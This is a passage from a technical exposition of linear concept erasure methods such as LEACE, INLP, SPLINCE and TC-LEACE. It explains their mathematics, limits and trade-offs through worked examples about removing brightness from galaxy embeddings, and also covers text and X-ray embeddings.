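| Orthogonal projection along σ | (0.61, −0.49) × (y − 0.8z) | 1.78 | 0.36 |
| LEACE | (y − 0.8z, 0) | 1.64 | 0.36 |

INLP's first round changes the embedding least, but brightness can still be predicted from the result. The other erasers lower the R² for y because they remove brightness, which correlates with y.

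Orthogonal projection moves each embedding to the nearest point at right angles to σ. LEACE makes a smaller change on average because it can use one coordinate to restore part of another. *LEACE* gives an example in which the first coordinate is randomly −1 or 1, and the second is the first plus an unrelated nuisance that is also −1 or 1. Orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first, which reduces the mean squared change to 1.

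The choice between these two erasers makes no difference to a linear probe without a penalty. Both remove the same single direction, and a change in the probe's weights can compensate for any other difference between their outputs. The choice can affect penalised probes, distances between embeddings, and networks that use the erased embeddings.

*LEACE* reports an experiment that erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a method based on orthogonal projection. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69. The orthogonal method also lacked LEACE's constant term b, so the direction of projection may not explain the whole difference between the two methods.

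### What the measured brightness adds

If every image has a measured brightness, an even smaller change is possible. *LEACE* proves that the closest embedding with zero covariance is

x − σ(z − z̄) / Var(z),

which is the residualising formula from the previous section. The paper calls this version Oracle LEACE because it uses the true label of each case.

The difference between the two versions depends on how well a linear probe can read brightness. If the probe's R² for brightness is R_z², the mean squared changes are

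‖σ‖² / Var(z) with the measured value, and ‖σ‖² / (R_z² Var(z)) without it.

When Zhang and colleagues probed AION-1 for magnitudes, R² was about 0.96. At that R², an eraser without labels would make a change only about 4% larger than an eraser with labels would. If R² were 0.5, the change would be twice as large as with labels.

The difference can matter much more for a small embedding. Suppose an encoder outputs only y, and y and z have a correlation of 0.8. Residualising turns the output into y − 0.8z, from which a probe can still predict y with an R² of 0.36. LEACE has only one direction to remove, so it replaces every embedding with the mean, and R² falls to zero.

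However, LEACE has an advantage over subtracting measured brightness if someone later uses a nonlinear predictor. Subtraction can add brightness information to features that had none, as the experiments on confound leakage showed. LEACE's output is a function of the embedding alone, so it can't contain information about brightness that the embedding lacked.

### Several colour bands

To erase magnitudes in several bands, let z be a list of k magnitudes, one per band. Cov(x, z) is then a matrix with one column per band, and P must send every column to zero. The whitening and unwhitening steps stay the same, but the middle step now removes every direction in the span of the columns of W Cov(x, z).

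The number of removed directions equals the rank of Cov(x, z), which is its number of linearly independent columns. Erasing magnitudes in four bands removes at most four directions, even if the embedding has 768 coordinates. Adding the colours to z doesn't change the result, because each colour is a difference between two magnitudes. Adding the fluxes can remove more directions, because flux is a nonlinear function of magnitude.

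In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026), LEACE maps for 32 continuous properties removed 32 directions from text embeddings, as expected. Erasing a property with K categories removes at most K − 1 directions, so dividing brightness into ten bands and erasing the band would remove up to nine. Every band would then have the same mean embedding, so the guarantee for categories would apply to predictions of the band.

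INLP removes many more dimensions than *LEACE*. In an experiment with 18 parts of speech, *LEACE* reduced the rank of BERT's embeddings by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360, and a linear classifier could still identify parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

The rank doesn't depend on how strong the correlations are. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, demonstrate this with an extreme example. They constructed two embeddings of four numbers each and treated the whole second embedding as the nuisance. The corresponding coordinates had correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and all other pairs were unrelated. The covariance matrix C between the embeddings was therefore invertible. Since LEACE requires PC = 0, multiplying by C⁻¹ gives

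P = PCC⁻¹ = 0.

The map replaced every embedding with the mean. A probe could no longer recover even the last two coordinates, although the nuisance explained only 9% of their variance. With residualising, R² for those two coordinates was 0.91.

Four magnitudes are unlikely to cause this in an embedding with hundreds of coordinates, but it could happen if someone first compressed the embedding to a few coordinates or added many powers and combinations of the magnitudes to the list. In real data, chance covariances almost always give the estimated matrix its maximum possible rank, so erasing even an irrelevant nuisance usually removes a direction.

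Tello Ayala and colleagues propose removing only the directions whose correlation with the nuisance reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, their method removed the first two coordinates of the example and kept the last two in full. The weaker correlations remain, so the method doesn't achieve linear guardedness, but it suits their purpose of finding useful information that a set of expert measurements captures poorly.

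### Estimating the map from data

An investigator has to estimate μ, Σ and σ from a sample. For 768 coordinates, Σ contains 295,296 distinct variances and covariances. If the sample has fewer images than coordinates, the estimate of Σ has no inverse, so the formula uses a pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only along directions in which the sample varies.

Regularisation makes the estimated covariance matrix more stable. Shrinkage, a common method, mixes this matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix, which raises the smallest variances. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) uses a shrinkage coefficient of 0.005 and ignores directions whose singular values, which measure their association with the private attribute, are 0.000001 or less. Tello Ayala and colleagues instead calculate the amount of regularisation from the sample.

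For a single brightness value, regularising Σ doesn't weaken the guarantee on the fitting data. If M is any positive definite matrix used in place of Σ⁻¹, the map

P = I − σσᵀM / (σᵀMσ)

still gives Pσ = σ − σ = 0. Only the size of the change to the embeddings depends on M. As regularisation increases, the map approaches an orthogonal projection along σ.

Rounding can also distort the variance. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its mean square is 10,000.01, and subtracting the squared mean of 10,000 leaves a variance of 0.01. Single-precision numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding could change the variance by several per cent. Centring the embeddings first and calculating in double precision avoids this, and *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* centres its embeddings in double precision.

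Even without rounding error, the covariance is exactly zero only in the data used to fit the eraser. He et al. point out that a fully optimised logistic probe on those data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so this score is not evidence that the eraser works on new data.

The remaining error depends on the sample size. If the embedding and brightness are jointly normal and the number of images n is much larger than the number of coordinates d, a linear probe with unlimited new data could still explain a share of about

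(d − 1) / n

of the variance in brightness. With 768 coordinates and 54,204 images, the size of Zhang and colleagues' fitting set, this is 1.4%. With 10,000 images it is about 8%. Regularising Σ doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the estimate of σ.

The investigator should fit the eraser on the training folds alone, as with residualising. Otherwise a brightness probe can score worse than a constant guess on the test fold, which makes the erasure look better than it is.

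A larger sample doesn't help if the new data come from a different population. On encoder A, the eraser fitted at ρ = 0.8 outputs y − 0.8z. If y and z are unrelated in the new data, this output has a covariance of −0.8 with z, and a new linear probe can explain 39% of the variance in brightness. The eraser has to subtract 0.8z to cancel y's correlation with brightness in the fitting data, but the same subtraction introduces a correlation in new data where y has none.

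The guarantee applies only to the vectors the eraser produces. Zhang and colleagues erased a galaxy's apparent spatial extent from the output of AION-1's first block, but a probe could decode it again one layer later. The same could happen with brightness, so an investigator controlling for brightness should erase it from the embedding the probe uses, not from an earlier layer. An eraser can also become outdated if the encoder continues to train, because training may move the information into other directions. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* therefore refits its eraser every five passes through the training data.

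### Removing source and language from document embeddings

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) tested LEACE on two confounders that researchers often know, a document's source and its language. These are categorical rather than continuous like brightness, but they cause a similar problem. Documents from the same source or in the same language can lie close together in embedding space even when they discuss different subjects.

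In one experiment, the researchers used summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. For each pair of languages, they combined 1,024 pairs of summaries of the same decisions with 1,760 unpaired summaries. They fitted the eraser using only the language labels, then searched for each paired summary's counterpart in the other language. The table shows how often the counterpart was the closest match.

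| Embedding model | Languages | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large | German and Italian | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| E5-base | German and French | 17.8% | 74.8% |
| Nomic-v2 | French and Italian | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| MiniLM | German and Italian | 0.3% | 2.3% |

All ten models improved on all three language pairs, but by very different amounts. Removing a confounder can't add information that an embedding lacks. MiniLM remained poor after erasure, presumably because it already represented the content of these languages badly.

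Fan and colleagues also grouped congressional bill summaries and newspaper articles into clusters by embedding and measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the main topic of their cluster. Erasing the source raised purity for every model, at most from 0.380 to 0.549. The gains were less consistent for executive orders and newspaper articles, where purity barely changed for one model, from 0.289 to 0.290.

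In the document-matching experiments, erasure tended to help more when more of the embedding's variance lay along its main direction, with a correlation of 0.79. In the German and French summaries, that direction separated the two languages almost perfectly. EuclidFM's neighbouring objects tend to have similar magnitudes, so erasing brightness could plausibly improve searches for similar objects too, although Fan and colleagues didn't test this.

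To check whether erasure damaged the embeddings, the researchers applied erasers fitted on two of their datasets to other document collections. Average performance on legal and news searches did not fall, which suggests that removing one direction did little harm to them in general. This check doesn't test whether source or language remained unreadable in the new collections.

Erasing the source from English news articles didn't help. These came from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles, so the eraser had little data to estimate each outlet's mean. Dividing brightness into many narrow bands could cause the same problem. Treating brightness as one continuous value avoids this but guarantees less.

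The court summaries were also a favourable case because the same decisions appeared in both languages, so knowing a summary's language gave little information about which decision it described. Brightness and redshift, however, are physically related, so an eraser that removes one will usually remove some information about the other.

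## Erasing brightness when the target is correlated with it

When brightness and the target are correlated, even a perfect eraser lowers a probe's score. The correlation alone determines how much of this loss is unavoidable.

### The highest score a probe can reach

As before, y and z each have mean 0 and variance 1. Write the target as y = ρz + e, where e is the part of y that brightness can't predict, so e has zero covariance with z. Let s be a linear probe's prediction from an embedding that satisfies linear guardedness. Every coordinate of that embedding has zero covariance with z, so s does too. Then

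Var(y − s) = Var(ρz + e − s)

= ρ² + Var(e − s)

≥ ρ².

After brightness is erased, any linear probe's mean squared error is at least ρ² times the target's variance, where ρ is the correlation between the target and brightness. Its R² therefore can't exceed 1 − ρ², with or without a regularization penalty. A probe reaches this limit only if it can exactly recover e, the part of the target that is uncorrelated with brightness.

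With several colour bands, the best linear prediction of y from all the magnitudes replaces ρz, and the ceiling is 1 minus the R² of that regression. Adding bands usually lowers the ceiling. AION-1's R² for redshift from photometry alone was 0.869. If a linear regression on the magnitudes did equally well, erasing all the magnitudes would limit a redshift probe to an R² of about 0.13, however much the encoder had learned from the galaxies' shapes.

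The ceiling applies to nonlinear erasers too. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) proved the same limit for predictors of any kind, provided that no predictor can estimate the nuisance from the representation better than by guessing its mean. They also proved that a representation that preserves the target completely must leave at least a fraction ρ² of the nuisance's variance predictable, because the target itself predicts that much.

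Between these extremes there is a trade-off. If a share α of the variance in brightness remains readable, with α between 0 and ρ², their formula for the highest possible R² for y can be rearranged as

(ρ√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))².

| Variance in brightness still readable | Highest R² for y at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.68 |
| 25% | 0.85 |
| 64% | 1 |

The limit rises steeply at first as more brightness remains readable, so a small error in the erasure can matter. Sampling error alone can leave 1% or more of the variance in brightness readable in new data. A probe that scores 0.45 after erasure, when the limit under complete erasure is 0.36, may therefore be using the remaining brightness.

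For yes-or-no properties, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss in bits. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays are bright and half are dark, and that 90% of the bright ones but only 10% of the dark ones show a disease. The diagnosis carries 1 bit of information, and a representation that is independent of brightness can keep at most 0.2 bits of it. It can reach this limit by revealing the diagnosis for 20% of the images, chosen so that bright and dark images have the same mix of revealed diagnoses, and nothing about the rest.

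### What a drop in the score shows

Erasing brightness from encoder A, which stores y and z, lowers the R² for y from 1 to 0.36. For encoder B, which stores only z, R² falls from 0.64 to 0. For the encoder that stores z and a noisy copy of y, it falls from 0.74 to 0.10.

All three lose 0.64. A linear probe can read brightness exactly from all three embeddings, so the best prediction of y combines a part based on brightness, which accounts for ρ² of the variance, with a part based on whatever else the embedding contains. Erasure removes the brightness part. An encoder that encodes the target perfectly therefore loses exactly as much as one that has no information about the target beyond brightness, so the size of the drop can't distinguish them.

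The score that remains after erasure is more useful. Dividing it by the ceiling of 0.36 gives 1 for A, 0.26 for the encoder with the noisy copy and 0 for B. These are the partial R² values from the combined fit on the embedding and brightness.

This calculation holds only if the embedding stores brightness separately from the target. If an encoder outputs only y, LEACE leaves nothing, and the result is indistinguishable from B's, even though this encoder stored the target perfectly and B stored only brightness. A real embedding has hundreds of coordinates, so a complete loss is unlikely, but a score near zero still doesn't prove that the target was absent.

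### How probe-based erasers damage the target

Some erasers remove more information about the target than its correlation with brightness requires. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied methods that train a classifier to predict the nuisance and use it to decide what to remove, such as INLP, which repeatedly projects out the classifier's weights. They proved that the classifier can put weight on the target's features even when the nuisance's own features are enough to predict the nuisance perfectly.

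The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression without a regularisation penalty approaches the same solution when a linear boundary can separate the classes.

A small example shows why the target's features get used. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. One is 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for patients without it. The other is positive for bright images and negative for dark ones. The data contain four kinds of image:

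| Image | Embedding | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, slightly bright | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| No disease, slightly dark | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| No disease, very bright | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Disease, very dark | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A classifier that uses only the second coordinate separates bright from dark images perfectly, with a margin of 1. Adding the two coordinates also separates them perfectly and increases the margin to 1.41, because the disease coordinate moves the slightly bright and slightly dark images away from the boundary. The classifier with the largest margin therefore weights both coordinates equally.

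INLP then projects out that combination. The first two kinds of image become identical, so no probe can identify which patients have the disease. The other two kinds still differ in brightness, and both output coordinates now mix brightness with the diagnosis. Further rounds of INLP can't restore the information that the first round removed.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on text, using classifiers trained on examples with only one value of the nuisance. The nuisance couldn't help these classifiers, so erasing it should not have affected them. In one task, the target was whether one sentence contradicted another, and the nuisance was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every strength of association they tested between target and nuisance, except zero. On two sets of tweets, where the nuisances were the author's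 gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% when the target and nuisance were associated.

Stopping INLP early isn't a reliable solution. In an artificial dataset, the target was whether a sentence contained a number word, the nuisance was the sentence's length, and the two labels agreed 80% of the time. A natural place to stop is when accuracy on the target begins to drop. At that point, changing the length altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, which was more than before INLP, so the partial erasure had made the classifier depend more on sentence length.

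These results undermine amnesic probing, a method that removes a property with INLP and treats a drop in performance as evidence that the model was using that property. Here, performance dropped even though the classifiers had not used the nuisance. The same could happen to a redshift probe trained on galaxies of equal brightness if someone then erased brightness with INLP fitted on a sample in which brightness and redshift were correlated.

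Adversarial training has a related problem. It trains extra layers so that one classifier can predict the target from their output but another can't predict the nuisance. Kumar and colleagues proved that this training can favour a representation that still uses the nuisance over one that doesn't, even when the nuisance classifier does equally badly on both. In the experiment on contradictions, adversarial training reduced the dependence on negation words but didn't eliminate it.

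They suggest a simple check: an eraser should not affect a classifier that doesn't use the nuisance variable. LEACE doesn't rely on a fitted classifier, but it fails this check too. On encoder A, a probe that reads only the first coordinate predicts y perfectly without using brightness. LEACE changes that coordinate from y to y − 0.8z, and the same probe's R² falls to 0.36. Every eraser that achieves linear guardedness must fail here, because linear guardedness puts a ceiling of 0.36 on R². The check therefore rules out linear guardedness as a goal whenever a probe that doesn't use brightness scores above the ceiling.

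### Keeping the covariance with the target

SPLINCE tries to limit the damage without giving up linear guardedness. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed it to meet two constraints:

Cov(r(x), z) = 0 and Cov(r(x), y) = Cov(x, y).

SPLINCE chooses an affine map that satisfies two constraints: it must achieve linear guardedness, and it must preserve every coordinate's covariance with the target. Among the maps that satisfy both, SPLINCE uses the one that makes the smallest mean squared change to the embeddings.

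For a single brightness value, the map has the form

r(x) = x − σ g(x),

where σ is again Cov(x, z) and g(x) is a weighted sum of the embedding's centred coordinates. The constraints require g to have a covariance of 1 with brightness and 0 with the target. Subtracting σg then cancels the covariance with brightness and leaves the covariance with the target as it was.

Many choices of g satisfy these conditions, and SPLINCE uses the one with the smallest variance. To find it, whiten the embedding as in LEACE, so that u = W(x − μ), and let v = Wσ and t = W Cov(x, y). Remove the component of v along t:

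v* = v − t (t·v) / (t·t).

Then g = (v*·u) / (v*·v). LEACE has the same form but uses v in place of v*. In whitened coordinates, LEACE moves each point at right angles to the space that remains, while SPLINCE generally moves it at a different angle, which makes its map an oblique projection.

On encoder A, g = (z − 0.8y) / 0.36, and the output is

r(x) = (2.78, 2.22) × (y − 0.8z).

LEACE's output was (y − 0.8z, 0). The outputs of LEACE and SPLINCE both contain only y − 0.8z, and a linear probe for y fitted to either has an R² of 0.36. SPLINCE preserves the covariance with y by making the surviving signal larger, but this adds no information about y. It also changes the embedding more, with a mean squared change of 4.56 compared with 1.64 for LEACE.

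SPLINCE has no solution if Cov(x, y) and Cov(x, z) are parallel, because any map that sends Cov(x, z) to zero also sends Cov(x, y) to zero instead of preserving it. This happens with encoder B, which has only one coordinate. With several bands, there is no solution if Cov(x, y) is a weighted sum of the covariances of x with each band's magnitude.

Exactly parallel covariances are rare in real data because of sampling error, but nearly parallel ones also cause trouble. Suppose an encoder outputs z and an unrelated noise value n, and that in the fitting data n happens to have a covariance of 0.01 with y and none with z. SPLINCE has to preserve the first coordinate's covariance of 0.8 with y using only n, so it replaces the embedding (z, n) with (80n, n). This preserves every covariance with the target in the fitting data, but the output is pure noise. A preserved covariance is therefore not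 evidence that the eraser has kept useful information.

### When SPLINCE differs from LEACE

Holstege and colleagues proved that refitting an unpenalised linear probe gives the same predictions after either of two such erasers if they remove the same directions. To see why, let P₁ and P₂ be the two projections. The difference between x and P₂x lies in the directions that both remove, so P₁x = P₁P₂x. Any weighted sum of the coordinates of P₁x is therefore also a weighted sum of the coordinates of P₂x, and the same argument works in reverse. SPLINCE and LEACE both remove the single direction σ, so a refitted unpenalised linear probe makes the same predictions after either one.

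Experimental results agree with the theorem. He and colleagues compared the two erasers on embeddings of chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the target and a chest tube as the nuisance. When they applied the erasers to new patients, the AUROCs of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.003. The theorem doesn't depend on what the nuisance is, so the same should hold for brightness.

A penalty can make a probe perform better after SPLINCE than after LEACE, because the surviving signal is larger after SPLINCE. With a ridge penalty of λ = n on encoder A, R² is 0.35 after SPLINCE and 0.17 after LEACE. Lowering the penalty removes this advantage, so a fair comparison requires choosing the penalty separately for each eraser.

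The scale also matters when the eraser's output goes to a predictor that is not refitted. On encoder A, LEACE reduces the first coordinate's covariance with y from 1 to 0.36 and the second's from 0.8 to 0, whereas SPLINCE keeps both unchanged. A fixed classifier that relied on those covariances would have less signal to use after LEACE.

The published version reports that SPLINCE outperformed other erasers on benchmarks including Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies, and Winobias, which tests whether a model uses gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. Given the theorem, these gains must come from penalties, fixed predictors, or other departures from an unpenalised refit, so they aren't evidence that SPLINCE leaves more linear information about the target.

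Keeping the covariance also does not guarantee that a fixed regression will work. On encoder A, the first coordinate becomes 2.78(y − 0.8z) after SPLINCE, so the probe that reads it makes predictions that are too large. Its R² is −0.78, compared with 0.36 after LEACE. The predictions rank the images in the same order after either method, so AUROC would be the same.

### Two sources of covariance with brightness

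SPLINCE and LEACE both aim to remove all linear association with brightness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He et al.) shows why this goal causes problems when the target and the nuisance are both binary, and proposes a different goal.

Let π be the share of images with y = 1, and let a₁ and a₀ be the shares of bright images among those with y = 1 and y = 0. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean embeddings of those two groups, and c₁ and c₀ the covariances between the embedding and brightness within them. Then

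Cov(x, z) = (1 − π)c₀ + πc₁ + π(1 − π)(a₁ − a₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The terms with c₀ and c₁ come from brightness differences among images with the same target value. The last term arises because the two target groups differ in both average brightness and average embedding, so the embedding covaries with brightness even if it contains nothing about brightness except what the target implies.

In the hospital example, half the patients have the disease, and 90% of their images are bright, compared with 10% for the other patients. If the encoder stores the two labels as (y, z), with 1 for disease or bright and 0 otherwise, the decomposition is

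(0.20, 0.25) = (0, 0.09) + (0.20, 0.16).

The within-target part affects only the brightness coordinate, while the part that comes through the target affects both the brightness and diagnosis coordinates. LEACE erases the sum of the two parts, so it alters both coordinates.

### Why both kinds of guardedness can't hold

Linear guardedness, as defined so far, is a global condition, meaning that it concerns all the images together. Within-target guardedness instead requires the embedding to have zero covariance with brightness both among images with y = 1 and among images with y = 0.

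He and colleagues proved that an embedding can't meet both conditions and keep a linear signal about the target if y and z are associated. The decomposition holds for any embedding, including an erased one, so the proof has three steps:

1. Global guardedness makes the left side of the decomposition zero.
2. Within-target guardedness makes c₀ and c₁ zero.
3. What remains is π(1 − π)(a₁ − a₀)(μ₁ − μ₀) = 0. Both target values occur, so π(1 − π) isn't zero, and the association means that a₁ − a₀ isn't zero either. Therefore μ₁ = μ₀.

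If the mean embeddings are equal, no linear predictor of y can achieve a lower squared or logistic loss than the best constant predictor.

The conflict remains with SPLINCE, which keeps the covariance with y and therefore keeps μ₁ and μ₀ apart, so it must leave some linear information about brightness within at least one target group. It also remains with perfect nonlinear erasure. He et al. proved that if a representation is fully independent of z but still contains information about a y associated with z, then z must be partly readable from the representation once y is known.

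The hospital example makes the leak visible. The table gives the output of LEACE and of an eraser that works within each diagnosis.

| Image | Share of images | LEACE | Within-diagnosis eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, bright | 45% | (0.6, 0.5) | (1, 0.9) |
| Disease, dark | 5% | (1.4, 0.5) | (1, 0.9) |
| No disease, bright | 5% | (−0.4, 0.5) | (0, 0.1) |
| No disease, dark | 45% | (0.4, 0.5) | (0, 0.1) |

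After LEACE, the average embedding is (0.5, 0.5) for both bright and dark images, so a linear probe for brightness does no better than a constant. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can still recover brightness exactly, because among patients with the disease, a value of 0.6 always means a bright image and 1.4 a dark one.

LEACE also makes the diagnosis harder to read for the 90% of images that are either bright with the disease or dark without it. It reduces the gap between these two groups in the first coordinate from 1 to 0.2. A cutoff of 0.5 still separates the groups in this noiseless example, but a modest amount of noise would make many of the images overlap.

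He and colleagues derived this effect for noisy scores. Let β be the share of bright images that show the disease minus the share of dark images that do, and let Δ be the difference in average score, in standard deviations, between patients with and without the disease whose images are equally bright. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, global guardedness changes the separation to (1 − β)Δ between bright images with the disease and dark images without it, and to (1 + β)Δ between dark images with the disease and bright images without it.

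With β = 0.8 and Δ = 2, the AUROC is 0.92 for equally bright images, 0.61 for pairs that follow the usual association, and 0.99 for pairs that go against it. Pairs that follow the association make up 81% of all comparisons between a patient with the disease and one without it, and pairs that go against it make up 1%, so the overall AUROC falls to 0.67. This calculation assumes that erasure doesn't change how well the score separates equally bright images, but real erasers may change that too.

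### TC-LEACE

Task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, removes only the within-target part. Let C be the orthogonal projection onto the directions spanned by Wc₀ and Wc₁ in whitened coordinates. The map is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ C W(x − μ).

It has the same three steps as LEACE (whiten, project, unwhiten) but removes up to two directions, one for each target value. On the data used to fit it, the result has zero covariance with z within each target group.

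He and colleagues point out that TC-LEACE is ordinary LEACE with a different nuisance variable. They define one variable for each of the two target values. On images with that target value, the variable equals z minus the average of z over those images, and on all other images it is zero. Erasing both variables removes c₀ and c₁. Because LEACE is optimal, TC-LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine map that removes c₀ and c₁.

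In the hospital example, c₀ and c₁ are parallel, so TC-LEACE removes one direction. It leaves y unchanged and replaces each image's brightness with the average brightness for its diagnosis, 0.9 or 0.1 (last column of the table). The map uses only the embedding, so it works on new images without either label.

The eraser can still harm the target. If the difference between the groups' mean embeddings lies partly in the directions it removes, some of the linear signal is lost. If y and z are unrelated, there is no association to preserve, so removing two directions instead of one may do slightly more damage than LEACE would.

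### An illustration with continuous brightness

The proof and the map above apply to yes-or-no labels, but brightness and redshift are continuous. The extension below only illustrates how the idea might carry over, and is not a result from *Erasing the Wrong Thing*.

When y and z have variance 1 and a linear relation, z − ρy is the part of brightness that the target can't predict. Erasing that part means applying LEACE with z − ρy as the nuisance, so that

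Cov(r(x), z − ρy) = 0.

For encoder A, the covariance of the embedding (y, z) with z − 0.8y is (0, 0.36). The first entry is zero, so LEACE doesn't change y. The output is (y, 0.8y), and a probe for y still has an R² of 1. For encoder B, the covariance is 0.36, so LEACE removes the only coordinate and leaves nothing.

| Encoder stores | R² for y before erasure | After erasing z | After erasing z − 0.8y |
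|---|---|---|---|
| y and z (A) | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Noisy copy of y, and z | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| z only (B) | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| y only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y − 0.8z only | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |

In the first four rows, the last column gives the score a probe would get from the encoder's record of the target without using brightness. For example, the noisy copy alone has an R² of 0.5. In these cases, the probes fitted after this erasure also don't use brightness, so their scores would stay the same if the correlation between y and z changed.

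The result for B also holds for an embedding with many coordinates if it covaries with the target only because it covaries with brightness, so that Cov(x, y) = ρ Cov(x, z). Its covariance with z − ρy is then (1 − ρ²) Cov(x, z), which is parallel to its covariance with y, so erasing z − ρy also erases y, and R² for the target falls to zero. If the relation between brightness and the target is linear, a score clearly above zero on new data is therefore evidence of a linear signal beyond brightness. If the relation is curved, an encoder that stores only z and z² could keep a positive score.

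A score of zero is harder to interpret, as the last row shows. The encoder that stores only y − 0.8z has information about the target that brightness lacks, but its single coordinate covaries with z − 0.8y, so erasing z − 0.8y removes it. Erasing z leaves this encoder unchanged. The combined fit on the embedding and measured brightness distinguishes this encoder from B, which erasing z − 0.8y can't do, because it gives a partial R² of 1 for this encoder and 0 for B.

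### The price of conditioning on the target

Both conditional erasers need target labels for the images used to fit them. For a redshift study, that means galaxies with both brightness and redshift measured. Fitting the eraser only on the training data matters here too, because the target labels help determine what it keeps.

TC-LEACE also needs enough images for every combination of target and brightness, since it estimates a separate direction for each target value. He and colleagues give a rough formula for the brightness signal that estimation error can leave in new data. For an embedding with d coordinates, and n images with a given target value of which a share a are bright, a linear probe with the best possible weights could reach an AUROC of about

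Φ(√((d − 1) / (2na(1 − a)))).

Suppose we have 768-coordinate representations of 54,204 X-rays, half of them from patients without the disease, and 10% of the images in that half are bright. The formula then gives 0.65 within that half. For ordinary LEACE fitted to the whole dataset, with equal numbers of bright and dark images, it gives 0.57. A trained probe would usually get a lower value, because it must estimate its weights from limited data.

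Even with unlimited data, brightness remains readable through the target. After TC-LEACE,

Cov(r(x), z) = (a₁ − a₀) Cov(r(x), y),

so any linear signal about the target brings some signal about brightness with it. In the continuous example, a probe on A's output (y, 0.8y) explains 64% of the variance in brightness, exactly what y alone would explain. This is acceptable to an astronomer who wants to know whether an encoder represents redshift separately from faintness. It wouldn't be acceptable to someone who had to prevent linear probes from reading brightness at all, and who would then have to accept the ceiling of 1 − ρ².

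## What remains after linear erasure

Linear guardedness limits only linear predictors, and only on the vectors that the eraser produces. After erasure, the embedding may still contain nonlinear functions of brightness that are uncorrelated with it, or a later layer of the network may make brightness linearly readable again.

### Curved traces of brightness

LEACE misses curved functions of brightness for the same reason residualising does. If brightness z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, z² has zero covariance with z, so erasing z leaves z² in place. A linear probe can then use z² to predict a target that depends on it.

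The value of z² shows how far an image's brightness is from the average, but not whether it is above or below. If the embedding also contains z³ − 3z, a nonlinear predictor can recover z by dividing that coordinate by z² − 3. LEACE changes neither coordinate, because both have zero covariance with brightness.

Embeddings of galaxies may well contain something similar, because flux is an exponential function of magnitude. If magnitudes are normally distributed, a straight line in magnitude explains 64% of the variance in flux when their standard deviation is 1, but only 12% when it is 2. If an encoder stores both quantities and LEACE erases magnitude, the output is flux minus its best linear prediction from magnitude. This difference is high for the brightest and faintest objects and low for those in between.

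This remainder can make a redshift probe's score misleading. For nearby standard candles, redshift is roughly proportional to distance, and distance is proportional to 10^(m/5), so magnitude determines redshift completely. But if magnitude has a standard deviation of 1, a linear fit on it explains only 90% of the variance in redshift. The ceiling after erasing magnitude is therefore about 0.10, and a linear probe on the leftover flux scores 0.05. Dividing the score by the ceiling suggests that the encoder has about half of the possible information about redshift beyond brightness, when it has none. A flexible brightness-only baseline would reveal the mistake by predicting redshift perfectly.

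One remedy is to erase several functions of brightness together, such as magnitude, its square and flux, in the same way as magnitudes in several colour bands. Afterwards, no linear probe can predict any weighted sum of those functions better than a constant guess on the fitting data. In the standard-candle example, erasing magnitude and flux leaves nothing, so the redshift probe correctly scores zero. Erasing more functions usually lowers the best score a probe can reach on the target.

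Erasing even a very long list of functions of brightness wouldn't remove every trace of it. Suppose one coordinate is random noise that averages zero at every brightness but fluctuates more for faint galaxies. It has zero covariance with every function of brightness, so LEACE doesn't remove it. A nonlinear predictor can square the coordinate and use the result to estimate brightness. This could easily happen, since images of faint galaxies have more noise relative to the galaxies' light.

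### Erasing with kernels

To stop nonlinear predictors from recovering brightness, an eraser must account for nonlinear functions of both the embedding and brightness. Kernel methods do this by applying a linear eraser to a larger set of features.

A kernel measures the similarity between two embeddings and equals the dot product of two lists of features, one for each embedding. For embeddings of two numbers, the kernel (x·x′ + 1)² corresponds to six features: a constant, the two numbers, their squares and their product. A linear predictor on these features is a quadratic predictor on the original embedding. Other kernels correspond to infinitely many features, but a computer can calculate the kernel without listing them.

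In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) extended RLACE in this way. Their eraser searches for one direction to project out of the longer list, while a predictor tries to recover the concept from what remains. The time needed for the exact calculation grows with the fourth power of the number of cases, so they approximated the kernel. They then trained a small network to reproduce the projection's effect on embeddings in their original form.

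In tests on gender in word vectors and BERT embeddings, a kernel predictor still identified gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. Kernel erasure prevented predictors with the same kernel from identifying gender, but predictors with other kernels could still recover it.

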